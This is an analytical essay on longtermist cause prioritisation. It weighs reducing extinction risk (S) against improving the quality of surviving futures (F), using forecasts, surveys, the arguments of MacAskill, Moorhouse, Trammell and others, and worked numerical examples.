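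Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about what future agents will want. Agents with powerful technology might share the values we would hold after careful reflection, care about things we find neutral, or want exactly what we think is bad. There are far more ways to want something different from what we want than to want the exact opposite. On this argument, future agents will therefore spend more resources on creating what we value than on creating what we abhor. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge a large exception, which is suffering caused as a side effect of other goals. Factory farming, for example, arose from a demand for cheap meat rather than a wish to hurt animals. They think deliberate efforts to create happy minds could outweigh such side effects, but give no firm estimate.

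DiGiovanni disputes this part of the case most directly. Many people think a good future needs several things, such as happiness, freedom, knowledge and real relationships, whereas intense pain is bad on its own. If a good future needs five independent conditions and each has an 80% chance of holding, all five hold only about a third of the time. A future that lacks one may still contain plenty of suffering. DiGiovanni points out that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large new source of human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong about farming. He also calculates that even a one in a million chance of spreading wildlife, or simulations of it, to a million Earth-sized planets adds one Earth's worth of wild animals in expectation.

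Pessimists have another reason to want humanity to survive, according to Brauner and Grosse-Holz. Our descendants would probably share more of our values than aliens or another species that evolves on Earth. Pessimists who expect human settlement of space to be bad should therefore expect settlement by others to be worse. For an optimist, the others might create either a bad future or merely a less good one, so the effect on the optimist's estimate of the value of human survival is smaller and may go either way.

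DiGiovanni replies that settlement of space by others would have to be much worse than ours to make human survival the lesser evil, because it might never happen. If others would settle space with probability p after human extinction, and their settlement would be x times as bad as ours, x must be greater than 1/p. At a probability of 25%, their settlement would have to be more than four times as bad. They would probably also arrive later and reach less of space, so it would have to be even worse than that. Estimates of p vary widely, since some models of alien life imply that civilisations like ours are extremely rare, while other models imply that space will soon be crowded.

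Humanity might also find suffering elsewhere in the universe and relieve it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that this could outweigh the suffering that space settlement creates, assuming that future agents devote 40 times as many resources to goals we would endorse as to goals opposed to them. DiGiovanni accepts the rest of the estimate but thinks the ratio should be at most 10 to 1, which reverses the conclusion. Neither ratio comes from data, so the estimate supports little more than the possibility of relieving such suffering.

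Besides reducing extinction risk, work against pandemics and nuclear war prevents disasters that civilisation would survive in a worse state, with less cooperation and perhaps crueller values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing those lesser disasters has about half the long-term value of preventing extinction. They don't apply this argument to misaligned AI, because it is more likely to cause extinction than a recoverable collapse. DiGiovanni agrees that cooperation is valuable, but someone who mainly wants more of it can promote it directly.

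They conclude that preventing extinction from causes other than AI looks good on many views and roughly neutral on the most sceptical view they construct. Preventing a misaligned AI probably looks good even on that view, because the AI would also settle space. DiGiovanni thinks these results are less robust than they claim and would put more effort into reducing suffering. He still rejects trying to make extinction more likely, because doing so would betray people with other values, discredit the cause and risk other catastrophes.

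Another reply is by Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, a "red team" that committed to criticising the thesis before doing most of its research. The member who looked for the strongest case that extinction would be good ended up unconvinced, reasoning that most of the expected value lies in extreme futures and that a powerful AI that deliberately creates value seems much more likely than one that deliberately creates suffering. This conclusion carries some weight because the member was assigned to argue the opposite.

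Aaron Bergman's part of the reply challenges the value scale. He would not accept a week of the worst possible torture for any amount of happiness, and believes a perfectly informed, self-interested person wouldn't either. He finds no compelling argument that enough happiness can always make up for extreme suffering. If he is right, any gamble between a future with such suffering and the best feasible future is worse than extinction if it carries any chance of the suffering. This breaks the continuity condition, so a future with such suffering has no number on the scale and F is undefined. A common objection is that people can't imagine very large amounts of happiness and so underrate them. DiGiovanni answers that there are biases in the other direction too, since evolution favours creatures that find life worth living whatever it contains.

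### Option value

A person who can't tell whether the future will be good might still want humanity to survive so that wiser people can decide later. Those people could still choose extinction if the future looked bad, whereas nobody can reverse extinction once it happens. This option-value argument seems to suit exactly the cases where F is close to zero.

With the 65/35 split, F is −0.01. If people could recognise the bad futures and had just a 10% chance of stopping each one before it did any harm, the loss from those futures would fall from 0.14 to 0.126. This would raise F to +0.004, making survival worth having.

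The people who would want to end the worst futures are unlikely to be in charge of them. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* collects several versions of this objection. The inhabitants of a terrible world would need both the motivation and the ability to end it, and a world with both would probably not have become so terrible. Lukas Gloor, whom the post quotes, expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return while compassionate people have no control. DiGiovanni adds that once separate civilisations have spread across space, the distances between them may make it very hard to agree on anything.

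Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept the objection, although they defend extinction work. To decide against settling space, future people would need good enough values and knowledge, and enough coordination to stop every group from going. But such people would probably settle space fairly well, so the option to refuse adds little value. With a 90% confidence interval of −0.9 to 0.9 for the value of the future, their model put option value at 0.07. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, part of a master's thesis, reaches the same conclusion, but its author cites them and learned the arguments from others in the same community, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

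The objection changes the calculation above. Suppose the bad 35% consists of 25 percentage points of mildly bad futures, worth −0.04 each, and 10 points of terrible ones, worth −1.3 each. Their combined loss is 0.01 + 0.13 = 0.14, as before. Stopping every mildly bad future but none of the terrible ones would eliminate more than two-thirds of the bad futures but only a fourteenth of the harm, raising F from −0.01 to zero.

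Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, because later generations will know more and may find that inaction carries dangers nobody has yet noticed. One commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* doubted that even long reflection would lead to a good future, since humanity might still endorse harsh punishment or accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness. The commenter imagined AIs that reflect on whether paperclips should be green or blue before turning the universe into them.

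## How large each shortfall is

If surviving futures are good on average, raising S and raising F both help, and the room to improve each depends on how far it is from 100%. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* that his own views are close to a survival chance above 80% and an F below 10%. Several surveys are relevant to the first figure, but none measures S as Forethought defines it. The second figure comes almost entirely from philosophical argument.

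### Estimates of the chance of survival

The estimates MacAskill cites are now several years old. When he launched the series, he put the risk of extinction this century at 1% to 16%. The top of that range is close to Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe from any cause, not only AI, over the next hundred years. MacAskill also cites a series of questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus about whether a catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity and, if so, whether it will kill nearly everyone.

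A third source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in particular risks or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds that they did about equally well overall, so their record since the tournament doesn't show which group to trust.

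For AI alone, the usual reference is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers with papers at leading venues. In one question, respondents estimated the chance, with no deadline, that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that framing a question this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. The organisers repeated the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists those results only as "coming soon".

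The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest forecasts, made in May and June 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. "Slowly" means AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and "rapidly" means it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. A catastrophe again means more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. With rapid progress, the median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

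In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 survey's question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than researchers gave. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk because the models learned from human writing that includes the published surveys. In 18% of their explanations, they referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

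| Respondents | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | About 17% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
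| AI experts, 2026 | The same number of deaths from any cause, by 2100 | 15% (rapid progress) |
| Language models, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI, at any time | Median 10% |

Ord's event is the closest to a failure of S. Counting deaths can overstate or understate such failures. Civilisation might recover from a pandemic that killed a billion people, so most such disasters need not reduce the value of the long-term future to near zero. A permanent dictatorship might do so without killing a tenth of humanity. The 2026 experts gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. This would lower S only if it became permanent and left the future almost worthless. A milder but lasting change would lower F.

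The tournament's forecasts allow a rough estimate of extinction risk from the risk of mass death. The specialists' extinction figure was 30% of their catastrophe figure, and the superforecasters' was 11%. Applying those shares to the 15% chance of catastrophe that experts gave in 2026 yields an extinction risk of about 4.5% or 1.7%. The calculation mixes the medians of different groups, so it only shows that a 15% chance of catastrophe is compatible with an S well above 85%, at least before counting permanent dictatorships and takeovers that kill few people.

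Answers about "disempowerment" need adjusting too, because some AI takeovers may leave enough value to count as survival. Looser terms like "p(doom)" are worse, because Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that people who quote one may mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts his p(doom) at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

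A survey can also measure researchers' worries without giving any probability. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worries them most about AI. Only 3% put existential risks first. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about fraud or surveillance, which are already happening.

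On these figures, any S from about 80% to 99% is defensible, and the running example is near the pessimistic end. Someone who gives every AI researcher's answer equal weight should use the mean, which implies an 83.8% chance of survival. The median implies 95%, but it is the same whether the most worried respondents put the risk at 20% or 90%.

### Why surviving futures may fall far short

The case for a low F starts from Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay *No Easy Eutopia*, which argues that only a narrow range of the futures humanity might reach would achieve most of the possible value. They admit that this conflicts with intuition. In a "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people are free, safe and wonderfully happy, nature has recovered, and hardly anyone suffers. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, which summarises the essay, they say their intuition strongly favours a guarantee of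 that society over a gamble with a 10% chance of the best case and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. By the gamble test, this would put the common-sense utopia well above 10% of the best case's value.

They think the intuition is mistaken, partly because of how people have used the wealth they already have. People could have created a far better world with it, but they keep tens of billions of animals a year in factory farms and tolerate extreme poverty and war. Greater wealth and knowledge won't necessarily prevent comparable mistakes, some of which will be harder to notice. For example, future people will have to decide whether a small population with superb lives is better than a vast one with merely good lives, and no compromise is safe on every reasonable view. Choosing the small population could lose nearly all the possible value if every additional happy life makes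 the world better, while choosing the vast one could lose as much if only lives above a high standard do.

Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors, so that a low score on any one of them makes the total low. If there are ten factors and civilisation scores 80% on each, the product is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, close to the F in the running example. A civilisation with perfect scores on nine factors and 1% on the tenth would score only 1% overall.

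This reasoning can be taken too far. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* says that if there are hundreds of factors, the average future might have only about 10<sup>−20</sup> of the value of a near-best one, and that work on F would then probably matter more than work on S even if F were extremely hard to make progress on. Two hundred factors at 80% each do give a number of that size. But F is the average over all surviving futures, so even a 1% chance of getting nearly everything right would keep it at about 1% or higher, unless other futures were worse than extinction. There could be such a chance, because a society that reasons well about one factor will probably reason well about others. The unit is also defined so that at least one future in 10,000 is as good as the best feasible one, which means F can't be below 0.01% if no future is worse than extinction.

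A future can score low and still be good to live in, because the score compares it with a best future of enormous value. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one may sound barren or hollow, when it could be our own world without any of its harm and pain.

How far surviving futures fall short of the best possible future depends on the theory of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory "fussy" if few futures come close to the best on it, and "easygoing" if many do. A theory on which value grows in proportion to resources is fussy. On such a theory, civilisation could achieve most of the possible value only by using nearly all the galaxies it can reach for whatever produces the most value per unit of matter and energy. A hundred billion happy people in one solar system would achieve only a tiny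 fraction of that value.

### Whether people will aim for the best futures

A narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would aim for the best futures in the same way, and conclude that they probably wouldn't by default.

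Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, which help people pursue almost any goal, but this agreement may end once everyone has plenty. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied desires can both support a new hospital today. With the technology to redesign minds, the first might want to create beings in permanent bliss with hardly any desires, and the second might regard those beings as almost worthless. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more.

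Past moral progress gives only limited reassurance, partly because people shaped by modern values will naturally judge that history has moved in the right direction. Some of the progress also happened because mistreated groups organised, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and find new moral arguments, but people would have to want the advice. Politicians mostly choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether the aims are wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect many people to treat their own moral views the same way. If objective moral truths exist, they may be so strange that people decline to act on them. If they don't exist, people who start from different values have little reason to end up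 with exactly the same ones.

A more hopeful argument is that very rich people should end up spending mostly on others, because a second yacht adds less to their lives than the first, while helping a thousandth stranger does as much good as helping the first. But today's billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish desires also have no limit, such as wanting more galaxies than a rival.

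Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. One group may want a common-sense utopia and care little about distant galaxies, while a much smaller group wants to fill those galaxies with as much happiness as possible. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes the rest, both get nearly everything they want. The bargain is harder when both groups want as many resources as possible for different purposes, since any galaxy one group gains is lost to the other. Threats could make trade harmful. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them in order to extort resources from someone who does care, and carrying out even a few such threats could cancel much of the good in the future.

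The essay gives a rough guess of how much a good minority would control. If one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists might make up about 10/N of the people who want resources without limit, because most other people's wants are easier to satisfy. If N is 100, altruists would control a tenth of the contested resources. F would then be 10% before any trade, provided that altruists all wanted the right thing, value were proportional to resources, and everyone else created nothing of value. Each of these conditions is open to doubt, and altruists disagree with each other, so the match with the running example is only suggestive.

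In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of surviving futures below 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% because of arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after closer study. None of these figures is based on data, and a tenfold revision by one person who has thought hard about the question suggests that readers should consider a wide range.

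### Dichotomy

F hardly needs attention on an opposing view, which *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Dichotomy. On this view, almost every possible future is either nearly worthless or close to one particular, very high value, and nothing people do can produce much in between. If this is true, and people can change the chance of the worthless outcomes, following Maxipok loses very little. Bostrom himself wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide sharply into very good and very bad ones.

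Dichotomy is compatible with a low expected value. Suppose that S is 80% and that F is 10% because one surviving future in ten is as good as the best feasible one and the rest are worthless. If the worthless futures become locked in this century, they count as catastrophes under the definition of S. S is then 8% and F is 100%, but their product is still 8%. If every surviving future is instead worth 10% of the best feasible one, S stays at 80% and F at 10%. Dichotomy is therefore a claim about how value is spread across futures, which the average alone can't confirm or refute.

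MacAskill and Assadi examine three ways to defend it. One is Bostrom's suggestion that any sufficiently good civilisation would gradually approach the best possible course. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would then achieve perhaps 90%, much as a planet's gravity captures any object that comes close enough. MacAskill and Assadi reply that if an immortal dictator controlled the world, the future would depend on what the dictator wanted. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of having to change course. The same reasons for doubting moral convergence apply to societies with many rulers, though less starkly.

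A second defence holds that value has an upper limit. If a common-sense utopia is already close to that limit, most futures without a disaster will be nearly as good as each other. Suppose value is the hyperbolic tangent of total wellbeing, which rises steeply at first and then levels off just below 1. A civilisation with 2 units of wellbeing has 96% of the maximum value, and one with 2 billion has almost exactly 100%. Intuition supports some such limit, since few people would exchange a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better.

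But the limit must be low enough for most futures to get near it, and high enough that today's world hasn't already done so, or there would be little left to gain from surviving. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, other civilisations may already have created so much value that humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range the curve is almost straight, so doubling humanity's contribution nearly doubles its value, and the theory becomes fussy again.

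It is harder to believe that badness has a limit than that goodness does, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If goodness has a limit near a common-sense utopia and badness has none, a universe full of suffering could be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best future is good, since civilisation could reach about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems. Even a tiny chance of that future would make the expected value of survival negative. Limiting badness as well avoids this, but implies accepting a very high risk of astronomical suffering for a small chance of a little happiness. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit makes great futures easier to reach, but a tiny change in the balance can then turn a near-perfect future into one worse than extinction.

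The last defence is to accept that good futures are rare. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If valorium is over a thousand times better than the average of the other worthwhile uses, a civilisation that doesn't produce it will achieve almost nothing by comparison. They warn against inferring this claim from the fact that almost every way of arranging matter is worthless. That fact doesn't make the likely arrangements worthless, just as the vast number of ways to arrange metal doesn't stop General Motors from making cars.

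Evidence from human experience is mixed on how much better the best experiences can be. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight tend to grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Most people would also probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to three days of the best possible experience followed by ten years of nothing much, which suggests that the best possible experience isn't a thousand times better than those moments. However, humans didn't evolve to feel as much joy as possible, so other minds might feel far more. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems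 right given how indirect this evidence is.

Even if valorium is that much better, different groups may divide the universe's resources. If a tenth of the resources go to groups that produce valorium and the rest to groups that don't, the future is worth about 10%, which is very unlikely according to Dichotomy. People might also be able to change the shares. Raising the valorium producers' share from 10% to 11% before anyone settles space would add about one percentage point to F. This reply is weaker if value has a low upper limit, since a tenth of the universe might be enough to reach it, but it still works if the other groups create a lot of suffering.

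MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should average over both possibilities, and that this average includes many futures of middling value. They acknowledge that the case where Dichotomy is true could dominate the average, even at a low probability, if the best futures would be vastly more valuable in that case. They answer that the same reasoning would give still more weight to theories on which valorium is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better, until the expected value had no finite limit. That is a good reason to distrust the reasoning, but the possibility of divided resources is a stronger objection to Dichotomy because it doesn't depend on comparing value between theories.

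If Dichotomy held because great futures are rare, practical priorities might change less than the labels. Moving a civilisation from worthless to great would then count as preventing an existential catastrophe, but it could still require better values and institutions. Concluding that only work on engineered pandemics and AI control mattered would require a further assumption about which civilisations become great.

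### Two measures of relative scale

Forethought uses estimates of S and F to compare the size of the two problems in two ways. One compares equal absolute changes. Raising F by d adds S × d to the product, and raising S by d adds F × d, so the ratio of the first gain to the second is S / F. In the running example, this is 8 to 1, the same as the ratio between a basis point of F and a basis point of S.

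The other way, which MacAskill and Trammell prefer, compares equal proportional cuts in the two shortfalls. F falls short of 100% by 1 − F. Cutting that shortfall by a fraction r gains S × r × (1 − F). Cutting the shortfall in S by the same fraction gains F × r × (1 − S). The fraction r cancels, which leaves:

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

Suppose the chance of survival (S) is 0.8 and the value of surviving futures (F) is 0.1 out of a possible 1. A 1% cut in the shortfall in F then raises F by 0.9 percentage points and gains 72 basis points of future value. A 1% cut in the risk of catastrophe raises S by 0.2 percentage points and gains 2 basis points. The first gain is (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.2) = 36 times the second.

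If S and F are both strictly between 0 and 100%, the proportional ratio is greater than 1 exactly when S is greater than F. The ratio exceeds 1 when S(1 − F) > F(1 − S), which expands to S − SF > F − SF and simplifies to S > F. The absolute ratio also exceeds 1 exactly when S > F, so the same problem is always larger on both measures, though by a different amount.

| S | F | Equal absolute changes | Equal proportional cuts |
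|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher end and settle on a ratio of about 100. In the last two rows, S and F add up to 100%, so the proportional ratio is the square of the absolute ratio. This is why the proportional ratio grows so quickly as estimates become more extreme.

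In the running example, removing all risk of catastrophe would raise S from 80% to 100%, and the product from 8% to 10%. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would have the same effect, since 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%. In general, raising F to F / S increases the product as much as removing all the risk. If S is 99% and F is 1%, F only has to rise to just over 1.01%.

Small disagreements about S can change the proportional ratio a lot. With F at 10%, the AI researchers' mean estimate of risk gives a ratio of about 47, while their median gives 171. The ratio also depends on the value assigned to the best feasible future. If a person decides that this future is twice as good as they had thought, but doesn't change their view of any other future, F falls from 10% to 5%, the absolute ratio rises from 8 to 16, and the proportional ratio rises from 36 to 76. No project becomes more useful as a result, because a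 reform that would have raised F by one percentage point now raises it by half a point and adds the same value as before. A very large ratio may therefore mean only that the best feasible future has been assigned a very high value.

### Whether anyone can raise F

Priority depends on neglectedness and tractability as well as scale. MacAskill and Trammell guess that F is 10 to 100 times more neglected than S and 10 to 100 times less tractable, but these factors may not cancel exactly. At a scale ratio of 36, work on F is 360 times as valuable at the margin as work on S if F is 100 times more neglected and 10 times less tractable, but 3.6 times as valuable if those two figures are swapped. At a scale ratio of 1.9, the same two cases give 19 and 0.19, so work on S could be about five times as valuable as work on F. MacAskill therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable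 in priority.

Their own case for neglectedness gives one reason for doubt. The US government values a life at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of everyone in the country dying. If they spend far less, they may not know how large the risk is, and informing them could lead them to spend much more. By contrast, an advocate for the best use of distant galaxies would have to make people care about something they currently don't, and might face opposition, for instance from owners of AI systems who could lose money if those systems gained rights.

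Work done now on questions such as who is allowed to settle deep space may turn out to be irrelevant, because those questions will probably arise later than the danger of AI takeover, when AI systems can do much of the thinking. AI safety took many years to become an established field, so a new field may not be ready if superintelligence arrives sooner than that. MacAskill and Trammell think work on neglected parts of F looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away.

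A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia* who works on AI alignment doubts that the philosophical answers should change what anyone does today. The commenter would first make AI do what its operators intend and ensure that those operators mean well, so that humanity could then take as long as it needed to decide what the best future is. MacAskill replied that the questions do matter in practice, but conceded that the work is exploratory and that it is unclear how tractable it is. The commenter's plan already includes some work on F, since who commands a powerful AI affects the quality of the future as well as the chance of survival. The plan also relies on nobody making permanent decisions before humanity has finished deliberating.

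MacAskill and Trammell argue that tractability varies less between problems than scale or neglectedness does. If each doubling of resources solves 10% of a typical problem, it solves only 1% of a problem a tenth as tractable, and solving 10% of that problem takes about a thousand times the resources. For a problem ten times as tractable as the typical one, a single doubling solves nearly everything, and few large, neglected problems can be that easy. So most problems that people can make any progress on should fall within about a hundredfold range of tractability. This argument assumes that extra effort does no harm. A stockpile of masks is unlikely to make a pandemic worse, but a campaign for a particular space treaty could entrench the wrong rules. MacAskill mentions that many people who work on preventing astronomical suffering have concluded that they are "clueless" about how to do it.

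MacAskill and Trammell are most swayed by the example of AI safety. A decade earlier, they thought work on AI takeover looked speculative and intractable, with almost nowhere to work or donate. Research, new organisations and progress in machine learning then made it practical. They expect work on F to follow a similar course if people start with early versions of the later problems, such as which values to give current AI systems and who may mine asteroids. The example is encouraging, but it is a single success chosen in hindsight. The two cases also differ, because AI safety researchers could test their ideas on AI systems as these improved, while nobody will be able to check for a very long time whether a rule about asteroids led to a better use of galaxies.

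## When the two factors depend on each other

A ratio such as 36 to 1 is accurate only if a future rescued from catastrophe is as good as the average future that survives anyway. That may not be true, because whatever makes a civilisation likely to destroy itself may also make it bad at using the future if it survives. In that case, S × F still gives the correct total, but it can overstate the benefit of preventing a catastrophe several times over.

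### A well-run world and a badly run one

In Forethought's supplement on the two factors, MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world today is in one of two equally likely states, and nobody knows which. In the well-run state, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and a surviving future is worth 19% on average. In the badly run state, the risk is 38% and a surviving future is worth 1%. The overall risk is therefore 20% and the simple average of the two values is 10%, as in the running example.

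Out of 100 such worlds, 50 are well run and 1 of those ends in catastrophe. Of the 50 badly run worlds, 19 do. If someone prevents one of these 20 catastrophes, and each was equally likely to be the one prevented, there is a 95% chance that it was in a badly run world. The average value of the rescued future is then:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

MacAskill and Trammell compare this with 10% and conclude that raising S is about a fifth as valuable as it first appeared. But F is the average value of the futures that survive, which is not 10%. Of the 80 surviving worlds, 49 are well run and 31 are badly run, so F is (49 × 19% + 31 × 1%) / 80, or about 12.0%. The expected value is therefore 9.62%, not 8%, and a rescued future is worth less than a sixth of an average surviving one.

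Preventing all 20 catastrophes would raise the expected value from 9.62% to 10%, a gain of 0.38 percentage points. Multiplying the 20% risk by an F of 12.0% overstates the gain as 2.4 points. Half of the true gain comes from the one well-run world among the 20.

If safety and quality were unrelated, the expected value would be only 0.8 × 10% = 8%. The correlation raises the expected value because the best futures are also the most likely to survive. For the same reason, prevention can add less value.

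Prevention could even do harm while F is well above zero. In a footnote, Forethought suggests that the worlds with the highest risk of catastrophe may also have the highest risk of threats and astronomical suffering. Suppose the badly run future is worth −2% instead of 1%. F is still about 10.9%, but the average rescued future is worth 0.95 × −2% + 0.05 × 19% = −0.95%, which is worse than extinction.

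### How the action works

The 1.9% figure assumes that the action prevents the same share of catastrophes in both states. Other actions prevent a larger share in one state than in the other. Each action in this table raises S by one percentage point, from 80% to 81%, but the gains differ by a factor of 19.

| What the action does | Risk if well run | Risk if badly run | Gain in basis points of future value |
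|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 38% | 0 |
| Works only in the badly run state | 2% | 36% | 1 |
| Prevents a twentieth of catastrophes in each state | 1.9% | 36.1% | 1.9 |
| Cuts the risk by one point in each state | 1% | 37% | 10 |
| Removes an independent risk that is equal in both states | 0.8% | 37.2% | 12.0 |
| Works only in the well-run state | 0% | 38% | 19 |

Cutting the risk by one point in each state saves equal numbers of well-run and badly run worlds, so the rescued futures are worth 10% on average. If the risk is instead an independent one, such as an asteroid, some of the rescued worlds will destroy themselves anyway, more of them badly run than well run. The worlds that last are a representative sample of survivors, so their average value is exactly F. This is the case in which multiplying a gain in S by F gives the right answer.

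In general, the value of a rescued future is an average weighted by where the rescues happen:

R = Σ p<sub>i</sub> d<sub>i</sub> F<sub>i</sub> / Σ p<sub>i</sub> d<sub>i</sub>

p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of state i, d<sub>i</sub> is how much the action raises the chance of survival in that state, and F<sub>i</sub> is the value of surviving in it. The action's gain is its total effect on S multiplied by R. When MacAskill and Assadi's formula divides this gain into existential and trajectory impact, the difference between R and F appears as trajectory impact. Preventing a twentieth of catastrophes has an existential impact of +12.0 basis points and a trajectory impact of −10.1. The action makes no world worse, but it lowers the average value of surviving futures by adding mediocre ones.

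Actions that improve quality are less sensitive to the correlation. Raising the value of survival by one percentage point in both states gains 80 basis points. An improvement of the same average size gains 62 basis points if it occurs only in the badly run state and 98 if it occurs only in the well-run one. MacAskill and Trammell see no strong reason to think that successful work on F is evidence of a low S.

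Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), by Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato, argues that because the factors multiply, people working on one should act as if they were optimistic about the other. A project that raises S by only half a percentage point, entirely in the well-run state, gains 9.5 basis points. That is five times the gain from preventing a twentieth of catastrophes in every state, even though the latter raises S twice as much. The optimism should affect which worlds a person plans for, but it is no reason to think those worlds are more likely.

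### Which worlds need saving

Trammell had raised the general point in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018), and reported that neither MacAskill nor Ord had thought of it before. His example is about human psychology. Perhaps violence will keep declining until people live in permanent peace, or perhaps anger and impulsiveness will always lead to wars and torture. Someone who thinks the peaceful future would be very good and the violent one very bad should want to deflect asteroids, which threaten peaceful and violent worlds alike. But they might oppose work to prevent nuclear war, because such a war would mostly destroy violent worlds and so prevent their very bad futures.

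Few people would go that far, and the argument doesn't require it. If both futures are good but one is better, preventing nuclear war is still worthwhile, though less so than preventing an equally likely asteroid strike. Trammell accepted that stocking bunkers with food was an extreme case of the same problem, since the food would save civilisation only after bombs had destroyed most of it, but his point also applied to projects that stop the bombs from falling. Such a project makes a difference only if the bombs would otherwise have fallen, and a world where that is true is probably more dangerous than we thought.

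A commenter on the post objected that human nature isn't fixed. Someone who would have started a nuclear war is evidence of how people behave now, but culture, social science or changes to human biology could make people much less violent over the following centuries. The commenter compared giving up on such a world to letting a child keep a gun on the grounds that an accident would prove the child had always been reckless. Trammell thought this was a good argument against relying on the nuclear example, and added that the value of a rescued future could also depend on other things, such as how technology develops.

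To put numbers on the objection, suppose a badly run world that survives has an even chance of reforming and becoming as good as a well-run one. Its value rises from 1% to 10%, and the average rescued future is worth about 10.5%, compared with 15.5% for the average survivor. Rescue is therefore worth two-thirds as much as ordinary survival, instead of less than a sixth. So the size of the discount depends mainly on how long bad management lasts. If advanced AI makes current institutions permanent, there may be little time for reform.

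Another commenter observed that many disasters would be accidents, which aren't evidence of a violent future. Trammell conceded that preventing nuclear war might therefore not be very different from deflecting asteroids. But accidents can be evidence of carelessness. A government that nearly launches its missiles because of a faulty radar may also be careless with AI. Moorhouse similarly expects survival and quality to be correlated, because surviving suggests competence, which should also help a civilisation create a good future.

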